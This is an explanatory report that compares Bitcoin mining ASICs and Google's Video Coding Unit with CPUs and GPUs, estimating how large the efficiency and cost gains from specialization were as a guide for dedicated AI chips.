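# Bitcoin mining and video encoding chips as precedents for specialized AI chips

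## What is a chip built for one algorithm?

An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, is a chip designed for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Most processors run whatever program their owner loads, but an ASIC's designers fix its computation when they lay out the circuits. In exchange, the chip does the same work faster and with less electricity and silicon. Bitcoin mining and video encoding are two large computing jobs that have moved to ASICs. In Bitcoin mining, computers compete in a guessing contest to add transactions to the digital currency's shared ledger. Video encoding compresses video for storage and streaming.

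Much of the world's AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that carry out many similar operations in parallel. Bitcoin miners also used GPUs, until dedicated chips outperformed those GPUs by a factor of about a thousand. Whether dedicated chips could do the same for AI depends on what that factor measures and how closely running an AI model resembles mining.

### From general-purpose chips to dedicated ones

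In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip to put in a calculator. Intel could have wired the calculator's functions into the silicon, but instead it built a processor that took its instructions from software, so that the same chip could be used in many other products (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*). The chip, released in 1971 as the 4004, was the first commercial microprocessor.

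Its descendants are central processing units (CPUs), the most flexible chips in common use. A CPU must run any program reasonably well, so its designers give much of the chip's area to cache (memory close to the processor), which leaves less for arithmetic. GPU designers give more of the area to arithmetic and less to cache. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel server CPU that could perform 28 calculations at once with an Nvidia P100 GPU that could perform 3,584, at roughly a third of the clock speed. The GPU could also move nearly ten times as much data per second to and from memory, though each item took longer to arrive. This design works well for thousands of similar, independent calculations but poorly for most ordinary software.

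A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture and reconfigure later. This flexibility makes an FPGA larger, slower and more power-hungry than an ASIC. Kuon and Rose (2007) estimated the difference in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* by building the same set of designs on an FPGA and as ASICs, using similar manufacturing technology for both. For plain logic, the FPGA versions needed 35 times the area, ran three to four times slower, and drew about 14 times the dynamic power (the power circuits use when they switch). FPGAs also contain some fixed blocks, such as multipliers and memories, and designs that used these narrowed the area gap to as little as 18 times.

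An ASIC, built for one job, is the most specialized chip in the range. The research agenda *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2016) attributes energy savings of "orders of magnitude" to removing the layers that make a chip general, including the circuits that fetch and decode instructions. Designers can also give the chip exactly the memory, connections and voltage that the job needs. Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria (2026), in *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability*, point out that CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs can be reused for new applications, while an ASIC is no longer useful once its application ends. In one comparison from their carbon model, an FPGA's emissions were 164% higher than an ASIC's over a single application but 46% lower over five, because each new application required a new ASIC.

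These chips range from general-purpose to specialized, and the GPU is already partly specialized. Thompson and Spanuth class it as a specialized processor. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a Georgetown University research center, counts GPUs among AI chips, alongside FPGAs and ASICs. A GPU may therefore already contain circuits for the job an ASIC is built to do, and the more of them it contains, the smaller the ASIC's possible gain over it.

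### What a chip costs to make and to design

Manufacturers group their production methods into generations called process nodes, with names such as 28 nm or 7 nm. A newer node has smaller transistors that use less energy. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, advertises that its 7 nm node uses up to 55% less power than its 16 nm node and fits three times as many logic circuits in the same area. Its 2 nm node entered volume production in 2025. The nanometers in these names no longer correspond to anything on the chip. Intel's 22 nm transistors, for example, had gates 26 nm long and fins 8 nm wide (Moore, 2020, *The Node Is Nonsense*). Two companies' nodes with the same name may not be equivalent.

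A new ASIC is often made on a newer manufacturing node than the older GPU it is compared with. Part of the ASIC's advantage then comes from the manufacturing process, and a GPU maker could get the same improvement by moving to the newer node.

Newer nodes also cost more per wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips. The article *Defying Moore* puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at 2.6 times that of a 12 nm wafer. The 3 nm wafer holds more transistors, so the cost per transistor still falls by half, but almost all of that saving comes from the move from 12 nm to 5 nm.

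The non-recurring engineering cost (NRE) is the one-off cost, incurred before the first wafer is made, of designing a chip and making its masks, the stencils used to print its circuits. A set of masks costs over $1 million at 28 nm, more than $10 million at 7 nm and close to $40 million at 3 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*. Estimates of the whole NRE are much less certain. Thompson and Spanuth gave about $80 million for a specialized chip at the leading edge in 2018, or about $30 million on older technology. The consultancy IBS later estimated $725 million for a fairly large 2 nm chip, including $314 million for software, as Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reported. There is reason to doubt numbers that large. IBS had earlier estimated $542 million for a 5 nm chip, but if that were true, only two or three such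 chips would exist, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*. A company that can reuse existing designs and software pays far less.

The NRE is the same for a thousand chips as for a million. *ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a rule of thumb. If a company's yearly bill for a computation is at least twice the NRE, and an ASIC would at least halve that bill, the ASIC will probably save money. For example, halving a $20 million yearly bill repays a $10 million design in one year.

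### How to measure a gain

Engineers compare chips on several measures. Energy per operation is the joules used for one unit of useful work, such as a hash in mining, an encoded pixel or a piece of generated text. Throughput per chip area is the work a square millimeter of silicon does each second. Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the purchase price plus the cost of power, cooling and buildings over a stated period.

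These measures can give very different comparisons of the same two chips. For example, a hypothetical GPU completes 100 units of work per second, draws 200 watts, covers 500 mm² and costs $1,000. A hypothetical ASIC completes 1,000 units per second, draws 100 watts, covers 200 mm² and costs $2,000. Assume that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, both chips run nonstop for three years, and cooling and buildings are free.

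| Measure | GPU | ASIC | ASIC's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per chip | 100 units/s | 1,000 units/s | 10× |
| Energy per unit of work | 2 J | 0.1 J | 20× |
| Throughput per mm² | 0.2 units/s | 5 units/s | 25× |
| Purchase price per unit/s | $10 | $2 | 5× |
| Three-year TCO per unit/s | $15.26 | $2.26 | 6.7× |

A seller could truthfully claim a 25-fold gain for the ASIC, and a buyer a fivefold one. The figures also depend on other choices. The TCO advantage drops to 5.6 over one year instead of three, because electricity, where the ASIC does best, makes up less of the total cost. If the GPU was made on a 16 nm process and the ASIC on a 7 nm one, rebuilding the GPU at 7 nm, with the full 55% power saving that TSMC advertises, would cut the energy advantage from 20 to 9. The ASIC's price so far also excludes the cost of designing it. If this NRE was $10 million and the company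 makes only 1,000 chips, it adds $10,000 to the price of each chip, and the three-year TCO advantage shrinks to about 1.2.

Bitcoin miners had to weigh energy efficiency against purchase price. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) describes how FPGAs reached the market in 2011 with up to five times the energy efficiency of GPUs, but at a higher purchase price for the same mining speed. The energy savings took a year or two to make up for the higher price.

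A circuit's efficiency depends on the voltage it runs at. Lowering the voltage reduces the energy used for each operation but slows the chip, so the owner needs more silicon to do the same work. Magaki and colleagues designed a mining circuit and modeled servers that ran it at different voltages. The most energy-efficient server used 0.37 joules per billion hashes, compared with 0.79 for the server that was cheapest to buy. The more efficient server cost three times as much for the same speed, and each square millimeter of its silicon did less than a sixth as much work. A server between these two had the lowest total cost of ownership.

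### Three kinds of work

Thompson and Spanuth list four conditions under which a specialized chip performs much better than a general one: the work splits into many parallel calculations, is stable and regular, needs few memory accesses, and can be done with imprecise numbers. Bitcoin mining, video encoding and AI meet these conditions to different degrees.

A Bitcoin miner takes a summary of recent transactions, called a block header, and adds a number called a nonce. It then applies a function called SHA-256 twice. The function scrambles its input into a fixed-length number, the hash, and nobody knows how to work backwards from a desired hash to an input that produces it. If the hash falls below a threshold, the miner wins the right to add the block and collects a reward. If not, it changes the nonce and tries again. Taylor calculates that by July 2017 a win took about 2<sup>71</sup> attempts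 on average. Each SHA-256 calculation consists of 64 rounds that must run in order, but the attempts are independent, so a chip can hold as many copies of the circuit as will fit. Hardly any data goes in or out. The mining circuit described in *ASIC Clouds* contains no memory arrays, and the chips do not need to exchange data with one another. Three of the four conditions hold almost perfectly. The exception is precision, because a hash with one wrong bit is useless.

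A video encoder searches for a compact way to describe a video. Raw video is enormous, but most of each picture resembles the one before it or the area next to it. The encoder divides the picture into blocks and predicts each one, for instance as a patch of the previous frame shifted a few pixels to the left. It then stores the prediction method and a compressed, usually approximate, record of the prediction's errors. A picture can be divided and predicted in a great many ways, and the encoder looks for the smallest stream that a standard decoder can turn back into an acceptable image. A longer search generally finds a smaller stream. Services such as YouTube can split the job by sending different frames to different machines. Unlike a mining chip, an encoder has to keep whole pictures in memory for comparison, so Magaki and colleagues placed memory chips beside each ASIC in their video design,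 where memory rather than arithmetic limited the chip's speed.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that its developers set during training. To produce a token, the chip turns the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and calculates a score for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and starts over. The multiplications within one step can run in parallel and at low precision, but the next step has to wait for the token that this one produces. Reading the weights from memory is the larger difficulty. Suppose that a model has 10 billion weights of one byte each. The chip has to read all 10 gigabytes for every token, so a P100, which reads 732 gigabytes per second, could write a single reply at no more than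 73 tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic. Engineers call such work memory-bound. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can use each reading of the weights for all their replies. Training is less limited by memory because it handles many tokens at once. *Defying Moore* reports that an A100 GPU training BERT, an older language model, spent 73% of its time on operations limited by computation and 17% on operations limited by memory bandwidth.

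### What it means for an algorithm to be frozen

Stability is the condition that decides how long an ASIC stays useful, and the three kinds of work are stable for different reasons.

Bitcoin's protocol requires miners to use one hash function, SHA-256. Every machine on the network checks new blocks and rejects any that break this rule, so a miner gains nothing by computing a different function. To replace SHA-256, the people who run the network would have to adopt new software together. Mining difficulty changes every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, but the adjustment only moves the threshold a hash must fall below, so the same circuit still works. A mining chip can therefore become unprofitable when faster chips appear, even though its task hasn't changed.

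Video codec standards, such as H.264, VP9 and AV1, specify how a decoder turns a compressed stream back into pictures. An encoder can use any method to search for a good way to compress the video, as long as the resulting stream is valid. If engineers find a better search method after an encoder chip is made, the chip can use it only if its designers left that part programmable. New standards also appear every few years. An H.264 chip cannot produce AV1, but its streams still play on the devices people own, so it loses value gradually.

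In AI, an algorithm can be fixed in at least two senses. A trained model is fixed in the strict sense that its weights stay the same while it runs. A manufacturer could build those weights into the circuits to avoid reading them from memory, but the chip could then run only that model. The second sense is that the model's general design is fixed, meaning the kinds of layers it has and the order of operations within them. A chip built for one design can load new weights whenever developers train a better model, and becomes obsolete only when they move to a design it does not support. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, an ASIC that the company developed after forecasting in 2013 that voice search could double its need for data centers, is even less specific. Thompson and Spanuth describe it as a chip that could handle only neural networks, which come in many designs. No protocol or standards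 body requires AI models or their designs to stay the same, so a model remains in use unchanged only as long as its developers and users see no reason to replace it.

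## How much more efficient than GPUs did Bitcoin mining chips become?

Bitcoin miners have computed the same function since the network launched in January 2009, moving from CPUs to GPUs, then FPGAs, then ASICs. The first dedicated chips used roughly 40 to 55 times less energy per hash than a good GPU of the time. Chips on the same 28 nm process node as that GPU used about 400 to 800 times less. By 2025, a leading mining machine used roughly 3,000 to 4,400 times less energy per hash than a high-end gaming GPU. The best-known figure, a thousandfold improvement in total cost, falls to between 500-fold and 750-fold when the costs of both machines are calculated on a comparable basis.

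Here, a hash means one complete mining attempt, which applies SHA-256 twice. Speeds are in millions or billions of hashes per second (MH/s or GH/s), and energy use is in joules per billion hashes (J/GH). A machine that draws 5 watts for each GH/s uses 5 J/GH.

### From CPUs to the first dedicated chips

The earliest miners used ordinary CPUs. Even an overclocked six-core Intel processor reached only 33 MH/s, according to Taylor. The first public program for mining on GPUs appeared in September 2010 for Nvidia's cards, and a version for other makers' GPUs followed a month later. Nvidia's GTX 570 reached 155 MH/s, and AMD's Radeon HD 7970, a $450 gaming card, reached 675 MH/s, about 20 times the speed of the CPU. Energy efficiency improved less, by a factor of under six, from 2,385 J/GH for a pair of Intel Core i7 processors to 419 J/GH for the 7970, according to Magaki and colleagues.

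GPU miners soon began connecting five cards to one cheap motherboard to save on the rest of the computer, and many moved to warehouses for space, cooling and cheap power. FPGA miners followed in June 2011. A board with four FPGAs reached 860 MH/s, a little more than a 7970 GPU, but cost $1,060. The board lowered electricity bills. ASICs arrived 19 months after the first FPGA miners, however, so owners had little time to profit from the savings.

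Three companies raced to build the first Bitcoin mining ASIC. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas firm that already sold FPGA miners, took orders in June 2012, but its chip drew four to eight times more power than expected and the company had to redesign its machines. ASICMiner, founded in China that July, raised about $160,000 by selling shares online and showed photos of its chip on December 28. Avalon, also Chinese, delivered the first ASIC machine to a customer on January 30, 2013, and the machine earned about 15 bitcoins on its first day.

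ASICMiner's chip computed 330 MH/s on 2.5 watts, or 7.6 J/GH. That made it 55 times as efficient as the AMD GPU, which Magaki and colleagues put at 419 J/GH. Taylor puts the advantage at 40 times, which fits a GPU drawing about 200 watts rather than the 285 watts that Magaki and colleagues assume. By either estimate, the ASIC was far more efficient even though AMD made the GPU at 28 nm, about four generations after the ASIC's 130 nm process. ASICMiner chose that process because it was old and cheap.

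The advantage in purchase price was much smaller. Taylor calculates that ASICMiner's chip cost 4.4 times less than the GPU for the same speed. Prices also depended on what miners would pay. Avalon charged 75 bitcoins for a machine in both February and late March 2013, but the rise in bitcoin's value took the dollar price from $1,600 to $5,500. If both batches ran at Avalon's stated 66 GH/s, a buyer in February paid about 28 times less for each GH/s than a GPU miner did, and a buyer in March only eight times less. The chips were no more expensive to make in March, so Avalon was keeping more of the gain and its customers were getting less.

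GPUs then quickly became unprofitable. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 1 GH/s cost about $2 a day on a 7970 and less than 4 cents a day on ASICMiner's chip. The network pays out a fixed number of new bitcoins per block, so each new ASIC reduced what every other machine earned. Taylor's chart shows daily revenue falling below the electricity cost of GPUs, then FPGAs, and eventually the early ASICs.

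### The *ASIC Clouds* comparison

Comparing an ASIC with a GPU understates the effect of specialization if the ASIC is on an older node, as with a 130 nm ASIC and a 28 nm GPU, and overstates it if the ASIC is on a newer one. Magaki and colleagues come closest to isolating that effect, because their ASIC is a 28 nm design and the 7970, as Taylor confirms, is a 28 nm GPU. They designed the ASIC's circuit in detail and calculated how servers full of such chips would perform, but they did not build the chip.

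The circuit works like an assembly line with 128 stations, one for each round of the two SHA-256 calculations. On every clock tick, a new attempt enters and a finished hash leaves. The researchers used commercial chip-design software to lay out the circuit for a process from the manufacturer UMC, then estimated its speed and power from the layout. One copy of the circuit takes up 0.66 mm². At the process's standard 1.0 volts, it computes 830 MH/s, more than the entire GPU, but it produces about 2 watts of heat per square millimeter, so a server packed with such circuits at full speed would overheat.

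Magaki and colleagues therefore designed the server next. They modeled a standard rack server with eight rows of chips, including its fans, heat sinks and power converters. They simulated the airflow with air entering at 30°C and no chip allowed above 90°C. A program then searched through combinations of chip size, chip count and voltage. Finally, they used a cost model to add up the costs of the server, the data center, interest, and electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

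The server with the lowest total cost holds 80 chips of 300 mm² each. They run at 0.49 volts, about half the standard voltage, and at a quarter of the full clock speed. The paper compares this server with the GPU as follows.

| | AMD 7970 GPU | Modeled 28 nm ASIC server | ASIC's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.68 GH/s | 7,341 GH/s | – |
| Power | 285 W | 3,731 W | – |
| Purchase cost | $400 | $7,901 | – |
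| Assumed lifetime | 3 years | 1.5 years | – |
| Energy per billion hashes | 419 J | 0.51 J | about 820× |
| Purchase cost per GH/s | $588 | $1.08 | about 545× |
| Lifetime TCO per GH/s | $3,404 | $3.22 | 1,057× |

The energy ratio of 820 is the most useful number here for judging specialization because it doesn't depend on prices or lifetimes, though it does depend on voltage. At the standard 1.0 volts, the same circuit would use about 1.6 J/GH before any losses in the server, around 260 times less than the GPU. So at least a factor of three in the 820 comes from running the chips slowly at low voltage. Miners can do this because the circuit is so small that buying several times more of it is still cheap.

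The ratio could also have been higher. Some real mining servers connect their chips in series so that they need no converters to step the voltage down. When Magaki and colleagues added this to their model, energy use fell from 0.51 to 0.44 J/GH, which would raise the ratio to about 940.

### Why the thousandfold cost ratio is too high

The reported TCO ratio, 1,057, is larger than both the energy ratio and the purchase-cost ratio. If the two machines' costs were calculated over the same period, the TCO ratio would have to fall between 545 and 820, because some of the costs in a TCO rise with the purchase price and the rest rise with power.

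The published ratio compares the GPU's cost of $3,404 per GH/s, which covers three years of mining, with the ASIC's $3.22, which covers only a year and a half. Per year of mining, the GPU costs $1,135 per GH/s and the ASIC $2.15. That makes the ratio 529, half the published one.

A second problem, which favors the GPU, is that its TCO seems to leave out the price of the card. In the paper's breakdown, the ASIC's costs other than the server (the data center, electricity and interest on the building) come to $3.97 per watt over 18 months. At that rate, running the 419-watt GPU for three years would cost about $3,330. Interest on the card adds about $75, for a total of $3,405. The published TCO is almost exactly the same, $3,404, which leaves nothing for the card itself. Another GPU in the same table has a lifetime TCO below its purchase price.

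| Method | GPU, per GH/s | ASIC, per GH/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $3,404 for 3 years | $3.22 for 1.5 years | 1,057 |
| Cost per year of work | $1,135 | $2.15 | 529 |
| Cost per year, with the card's price added | $1,331 | $2.15 | 620 |
| Both over 1.5 years, with the card's price added | about $2,290 | $3.22 | about 710 |

The fairest of these measures depends on the job. For steady work, such as a company's own data processing, cost per year is the right measure, because a machine that lasts twice as long is worth more. But Taylor estimates that mining difficulty rose by an average of 13.7% every two weeks, so a machine earned more than half of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. A GPU's third year would have been worth almost nothing to a miner, so comparing the machines over equal, short periods is more realistic.

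Two further choices make the ASIC look cheaper. Its $7,901 is the estimated cost of building the server, while the GPU's $400 is close to a card's retail price, which includes the manufacturer's and retailer's profit. The ASIC's figure also excludes the NRE, but this makes little difference for Bitcoin. In November 2015 the whole network computed about 575 million GH/s, equal to the output of 78,000 of the modeled servers. If all of those servers had used one design, an NRE of $10 million would have added about $130 to each.

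### How real mining chips compared

Taylor's figures for several chips that miners could buy or run, and that were close to the modeled one, provide a test of the simulation. The table compares each with the same 28 nm GPU at 419 J/GH.

| Chip or machine | Process | Period | Energy (J/GH) | Advantage over the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon | 110 nm | early 2013 | 9.1 | 46× |
| ASICMiner | 130 nm | early 2013 | 7.6 | 55× |
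| Butterfly Labs | 65 nm | 2013 | about 6 | about 70× |
| BitFury | 55 nm | mid-2013 | 0.8 | about 520× |
| HashFast and CoinTerra | 28 nm | late 2013 | over 1.1 | under 380× |
| Later 28 nm miners, including Bitmain's | 28 nm | after 2013 | 0.7 | about 600× |
| Bitmain Antminer S9 | 16 nm | by 2017 | 0.098 | about 4,300× |

The real 28 nm chips were somewhat under 380 to about 600 times as efficient as the GPU, compared with 820 times for the modeled server, so the simulation was moderately optimistic. Magaki and colleagues also report an expert estimate that all Bitcoin ASICs together drew 300 to 500 megawatts in 2016. Dividing that by the network's speed a few months earlier gives 0.5 to 0.9 J/GH, which is near the model's 0.51. This is only a rough check, because the network was growing quickly and used chips from several process nodes.

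BitFury's chip suggests that good design mattered as much as the manufacturing process. Its engineers laid out the 55 nm chip by hand, and it used less energy per hash than the 28 nm chips that HashFast and CoinTerra released a few months later. It was also about ten times more efficient than the first ASICs, which were less than a year old. The makers of those first ASICs had hurried to get any working chip to market, so the first ASIC for a task may be a poor guide to how much specialization can improve efficiency.

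Some of these figures are uncertain. Taylor's figures of 66 GH/s and 600 watts give 9.1 J/GH for Avalon's machine, but Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines*, a reposted news article, gives 6 J/GH. Taylor also writes that BitFury's 16 nm miners, at about 0.07 J/GH, were 8,000 times as efficient as GPUs. They would be 6,000 times as efficient as the 7970 in the table, so Taylor's comparison implies a less efficient GPU.

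Any such figure for a 16 nm miner also compares new transistors with old ones. The S9's factor of 4,300 is the clearest example in the table. It is seven times the factor for the 28 nm miners, but the GPU used for comparison was several years out of date by then. Efficiency kept rising quickly, with the best hardware doubling its hashes per joule about every ten months on average, according to *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020). Fidelity's article attributes most of the past decade's improvement to better manufacturing.

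### Current miners against current GPUs

A fairer present-day comparison uses a miner and a GPU from the same year. In May 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain announced the Antminer S23 Hydro, a water-cooled miner. By Bitmain's own specifications, it computes 580,000 GH/s on 5,510 watts, or 0.0095 J/GH (usually written as 9.5 joules per trillion hashes). That made it the most efficient miner then on the market, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025).

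Comparable GPU speeds are harder to find because hardly anyone mines Bitcoin on a GPU any more. WhatToMine's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090*, a page from a site that tracks mining profits, lists that card's speed on dozens of algorithms, but not on Bitcoin's. Password crackers still measure how fast GPUs compute SHA-256, since many systems store passwords as hashes. The password-security company Specops tested Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming GPU released in 2025, with the cracking program Hashcat and recorded 27.7 billion SHA-256 calculations per second. Two earlier runs posted on Hashcat's forum, one by the user afd (2025), reached about 27 billion, although another user warned that the program had not been properly tuned for the card.

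A mining attempt needs two SHA-256 calculations, so half of the Specops figure, 13.8 GH/s, is a reasonable estimate of the card's mining speed. The start of the block header stays the same between attempts, so mining software computes that part only once, and it adds almost no work. MiningBoard's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* lists the card's rated power as 575 watts. At that speed and power, the card would use about 41.5 J/GH, some 4,400 times as much energy per hash as the S23.

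This is probably near the top of the range, because a GPU can draw less than its rated power. MiningBoard lists the 5090 at 310 to 400 watts on several other mining algorithms. At 400 watts and the same speed, it would use 29 J/GH, and the S23 would be about 3,000 times as efficient. A rough cross-check with the older RTX 4090 gives a similar result. WhatToMine lists that card at 3.15 GH/s and 250 watts for a double hash based on SHA-512, a function related to SHA-256 that takes more computation. In the Specops tests, SHA-512 ran 2.8 times slower than SHA-256 on the 5090. If the same holds for the 4090, it would use about 29 J/GH on Bitcoin's function.

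The efficiency gap between dedicated chips and GPUs of a similar age has therefore widened, from a factor of about 600 for the better 28 nm miners to at least 3,000. GPUs became 10 to 15 times more efficient at this task between the 7970 and the 5090, while miners became more than 70 times more efficient between the 28 nm machines and the S23. Unlike the 28 nm comparison, the comparison of the S23 with the 5090 is not between chips made on the same process. But the 5090 is a 4 nm chip, so newer transistors in the miner could explain only a small part of such a large gap.

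GPU makers also have little reason to improve at hashing. Specops tested Nvidia's H200, an AI GPU that costs more than $30,000, and it computed SHA-256 at only 55% of the gaming card's speed. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* attributes this to how Nvidia divides up the chip. Hashing relies on 32-bit integer arithmetic, and the H200 has only half as many units for that as for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Most of its AI work runs on tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one instruction and are of no use for SHA-256. A Bitcoin ASIC therefore competes with a GPU that devotes much of its silicon to other work, whereas an AI ASIC has to beat the tensor cores.

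## How much did dedicated chips gain in video encoding, and over what?

GPUs have no circuits dedicated to Bitcoin mining, but since 2012 Nvidia has built a small fixed-function video encoder into its GPUs, next to the programmable cores. The gain from a dedicated video chip therefore depends heavily on whether it replaces a CPU or a GPU. Google's video chip encoded 7 times as much H.264 video per dollar as a CPU server, and 33 times as much VP9. It encoded 3 to 5 times as much H.264 per dollar as a server with four GPUs, and a single chip was only about 1.2 times as fast as a single GPU.

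### Google's Video Coding Unit

People upload hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute. Phones, laptops and televisions need different versions, so YouTube converts (transcodes) each upload into several resolutions, and often into more than one codec. Each conversion decodes the upload, scales the pictures and encodes them again, and the encoding takes by far the most computation.

Google started work on a video encoding chip, the Video Coding Unit (VCU), in 2015, according to 9to5Google (2021). *Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the chip's design and its performance in Google's data centers. Each chip has ten encoder cores, and each core can encode 4K video (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) at up to 60 frames per second, in H.264 or VP9. Each server holds 20 chips, with two on each of its ten cards.

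The researchers tested the chips on vbench, a public set of 15 videos that differ in resolution, frame rate and how hard they are to compress. The baselines were a server with two Intel Skylake CPUs running software encoders and a server of the same kind with four Nvidia T4 GPUs. The tests used two-pass encoding, in which the encoder goes through the video once to collect statistics and again to compress it. Each job produced one output video, and throughput was measured in millions of output pixels per second (Mpix/s).

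| System | H.264 speed (Mpix/s) | VP9 speed (Mpix/s) | H.264 work per dollar of TCO | VP9 work per dollar of TCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Skylake CPUs | 714 | 154 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Four T4 GPUs | 2,484 | – | 1.5× | – |
| 8 VCUs | 5,973 | 6,122 | 4.4× | 20.8× |
| 20 VCUs | 14,932 | 15,306 | 7.0× | 33.3× |

The TCO covers three years of use. Google keeps the details of the calculation confidential, so outsiders cannot check the cost side of these ratios.

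The improvement of 20 to 33 times reported in the paper's abstract, and repeated by 9to5Google, is for VP9 alone. On H.264 the gain was 4.4 to 7.0 times. The VCU runs at almost the same speed on both standards, but the CPUs are 4.6 times slower on VP9, so nearly all of the difference between the two gains comes from the CPU baseline. VP9 gives an encoder more ways to divide and predict each picture. Software takes extra time for every option it tries, while a dedicated chip can test many at once in separate circuits.

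The gain also depends on the number of chips per server. Going from 8 chips to 20 raised the H.264 gain from 4.4 to 7.0, even though each chip ran at the same speed, because more chips shared the cost of one host server.

The VCU system did 6.7 times as much work per watt as the CPUs on H.264 and 68.9 times as much on VP9, though the VP9 test used jobs with several outputs. Both ratios slightly understate the VCU system's advantage, because the researchers subtracted the CPU server's idle power.

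In production, each chip encoded about 400 Mpix/s on jobs that produce all the resolutions of a video together, compared with more than 900 on the vbench benchmark. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the lower speed to a different mix of videos and the time needed to move video in and out of the server. Google had by then stopped encoding these videos in software, so they could not run the two side by side, but they report that the ratio between hardware and software was similar to the one on vbench.

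### The comparison with GPUs

The published ratios are all relative to the CPUs, but dividing one by another gives a comparison with the GPU. Per dollar of TCO, the 8-chip system did 2.9 times as much H.264 encoding as the T4 system, and the 20-chip system did 4.7 times as much. The 2.9 figure is fairer because the 8-chip and T4 servers each held four cards. The 20-chip server spread the cost of its host over ten cards, which might also have helped a server with more T4s.

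Per chip, a VCU encoded only 1.2 times as much as a T4 (747 Mpix/s against 621). The rest of the 2.9-fold advantage arises because each VCU card carries two chips and the cards also seem to cost less. The table implies that the server with four T4s had about 2.3 times the TCO of the plain CPU server, and the one with four VCU cards about 1.9 times. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that much of a GPU's cost goes to features that video encoding does not use.

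The T4 comes so close because it encodes video on fixed-function hardware rather than on its programmable cores. Until 2012, Nvidia's encoder was a program that ran on the GPU's programmable cores. It was much faster than encoding on a CPU but used a lot of power. With the Kepler generation of GPUs, Nvidia added a fixed-function H.264 encoder called NVENC. According to Nvidia, NVENC was almost four times as fast as the old program and used much less power. It could compress a 16-minute high-definition video in about two minutes while the programmable cores did other work.

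Intel had already put a fixed-function encoder, Quick Sync, into its Sandy Bridge processors, and AMD followed about a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *GeForce GTX 680 2 GB Review*. Tom's Hardware's *High Performance Video Encoding Using Nvidia GPUs* reported that Nvidia told developers a cheap GPU would encode as well as an expensive one, because NVENC does not use the programmable cores.

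If the T4 had lacked NVENC and encoded on its programmable cores at a quarter of the speed, the VCU's lead in Google's comparison would have been almost 5 times per chip and 12 to 19 times per dollar. This is only a rough illustration, since the fourfold gain from NVENC comes from GPUs several generations older than the T4. But it suggests that GPU makers had already achieved much of the available gain by adding a small specialized block to a general chip.

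The factor of 1.2 probably understates the VCU's advantage for a service like YouTube, for two reasons. First, Kuusela and Smullen (2021) point out in *Video Coding Unit (VCU)* that the chip's decoders limited its speed in this test. When a job decoded a video once and produced every resolution from it, each VCU reached 976 Mpix/s on H.264, 1.6 times the T4's single-output speed. The GPU system did not support such jobs. Second, GPU encoders of the time produced lower quality. Ranganathan and colleagues rated their quality as equal to the "superfast" to "medium" settings of libx264, the standard software encoder for H.264, and below its high-quality setting.

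The T4's speed also suggests that it searched less thoroughly. According to the paper, GPUs contained one to three encoder cores, while the VCU has ten. If three or fewer cores on the T4 did 83% of the work of ten on the VCU, each spent much less time per pixel than a VCU core. VCU cores have a similar trade-off between modes. When encoding 4K video in real time in a single pass, ten cores can process about 5,000 Mpix/s, five times their best speed in the slower two-pass mode. The paper does not report the T4's picture quality or power use in the test, and it notes that the chips differ in process node, so nobody can work out the VCU's exact lead over the T4 at equal quality or per joule.

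### What the speed cost in picture quality

An encoder can go faster by searching less, but it then produces a larger file. Engineers account for this with the BD-rate, the average difference in bitrate between two encoders at equal picture quality. On vbench, the VCU's H.264 files needed 11.5% more bits than those of libx264, and its VP9 files needed 18% more than those of libvpx, the usual software encoder for VP9. Some software encoding techniques do not fit the chip's pipeline, in which each stage passes its blocks on to the next. One is trellis quantization, which weighs many rounding decisions together.

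The gains per dollar don't include this penalty, which can be expensive because YouTube encodes a video once but may send it to viewers millions of times. A small share of videos accounts for most of the viewing, and for those it is worth using more computation to save bandwidth.

Ranganathan and colleagues tracked bitrates in both standards for about 16 months after the chips launched. The VCU's output was larger than the software encoders' at first, but the gap shrank steadily until the VCU's files were as small or smaller, even though the software encoders were improving too. Google's engineers did this by improving the programs that control the chips, without changing the chips themselves. For example, they chose better groupings of frames, made better use of the statistics the hardware collects, and copied ideas from the software encoders.

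The chips also made it practical to use VP9 far more widely. In software, five seconds of 4K video took about 15 minutes to encode in VP9 and used more than an hour of CPU time, so YouTube had made VP9 versions only of its most popular videos, some time after upload. With VCUs, it could make H.264 and VP9 versions of every upload straight away. The chip's VP9 files needed 30% fewer bits than software H.264 at the same quality. This is the more useful comparison for videos that would otherwise have existed only in H.264, and it shows that the chip saved bandwidth on them from the start.

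### Which steps Google put in silicon

Google's engineers chose which steps to build into circuits based on how much computation each step needed and how settled it was. The main encoding steps needed the most computation and had become stable enough to build into hardware. Decoding came second because the standard defines it completely. They left the rest in software, including job scheduling and rate control, which sets how many bits each frame may use.

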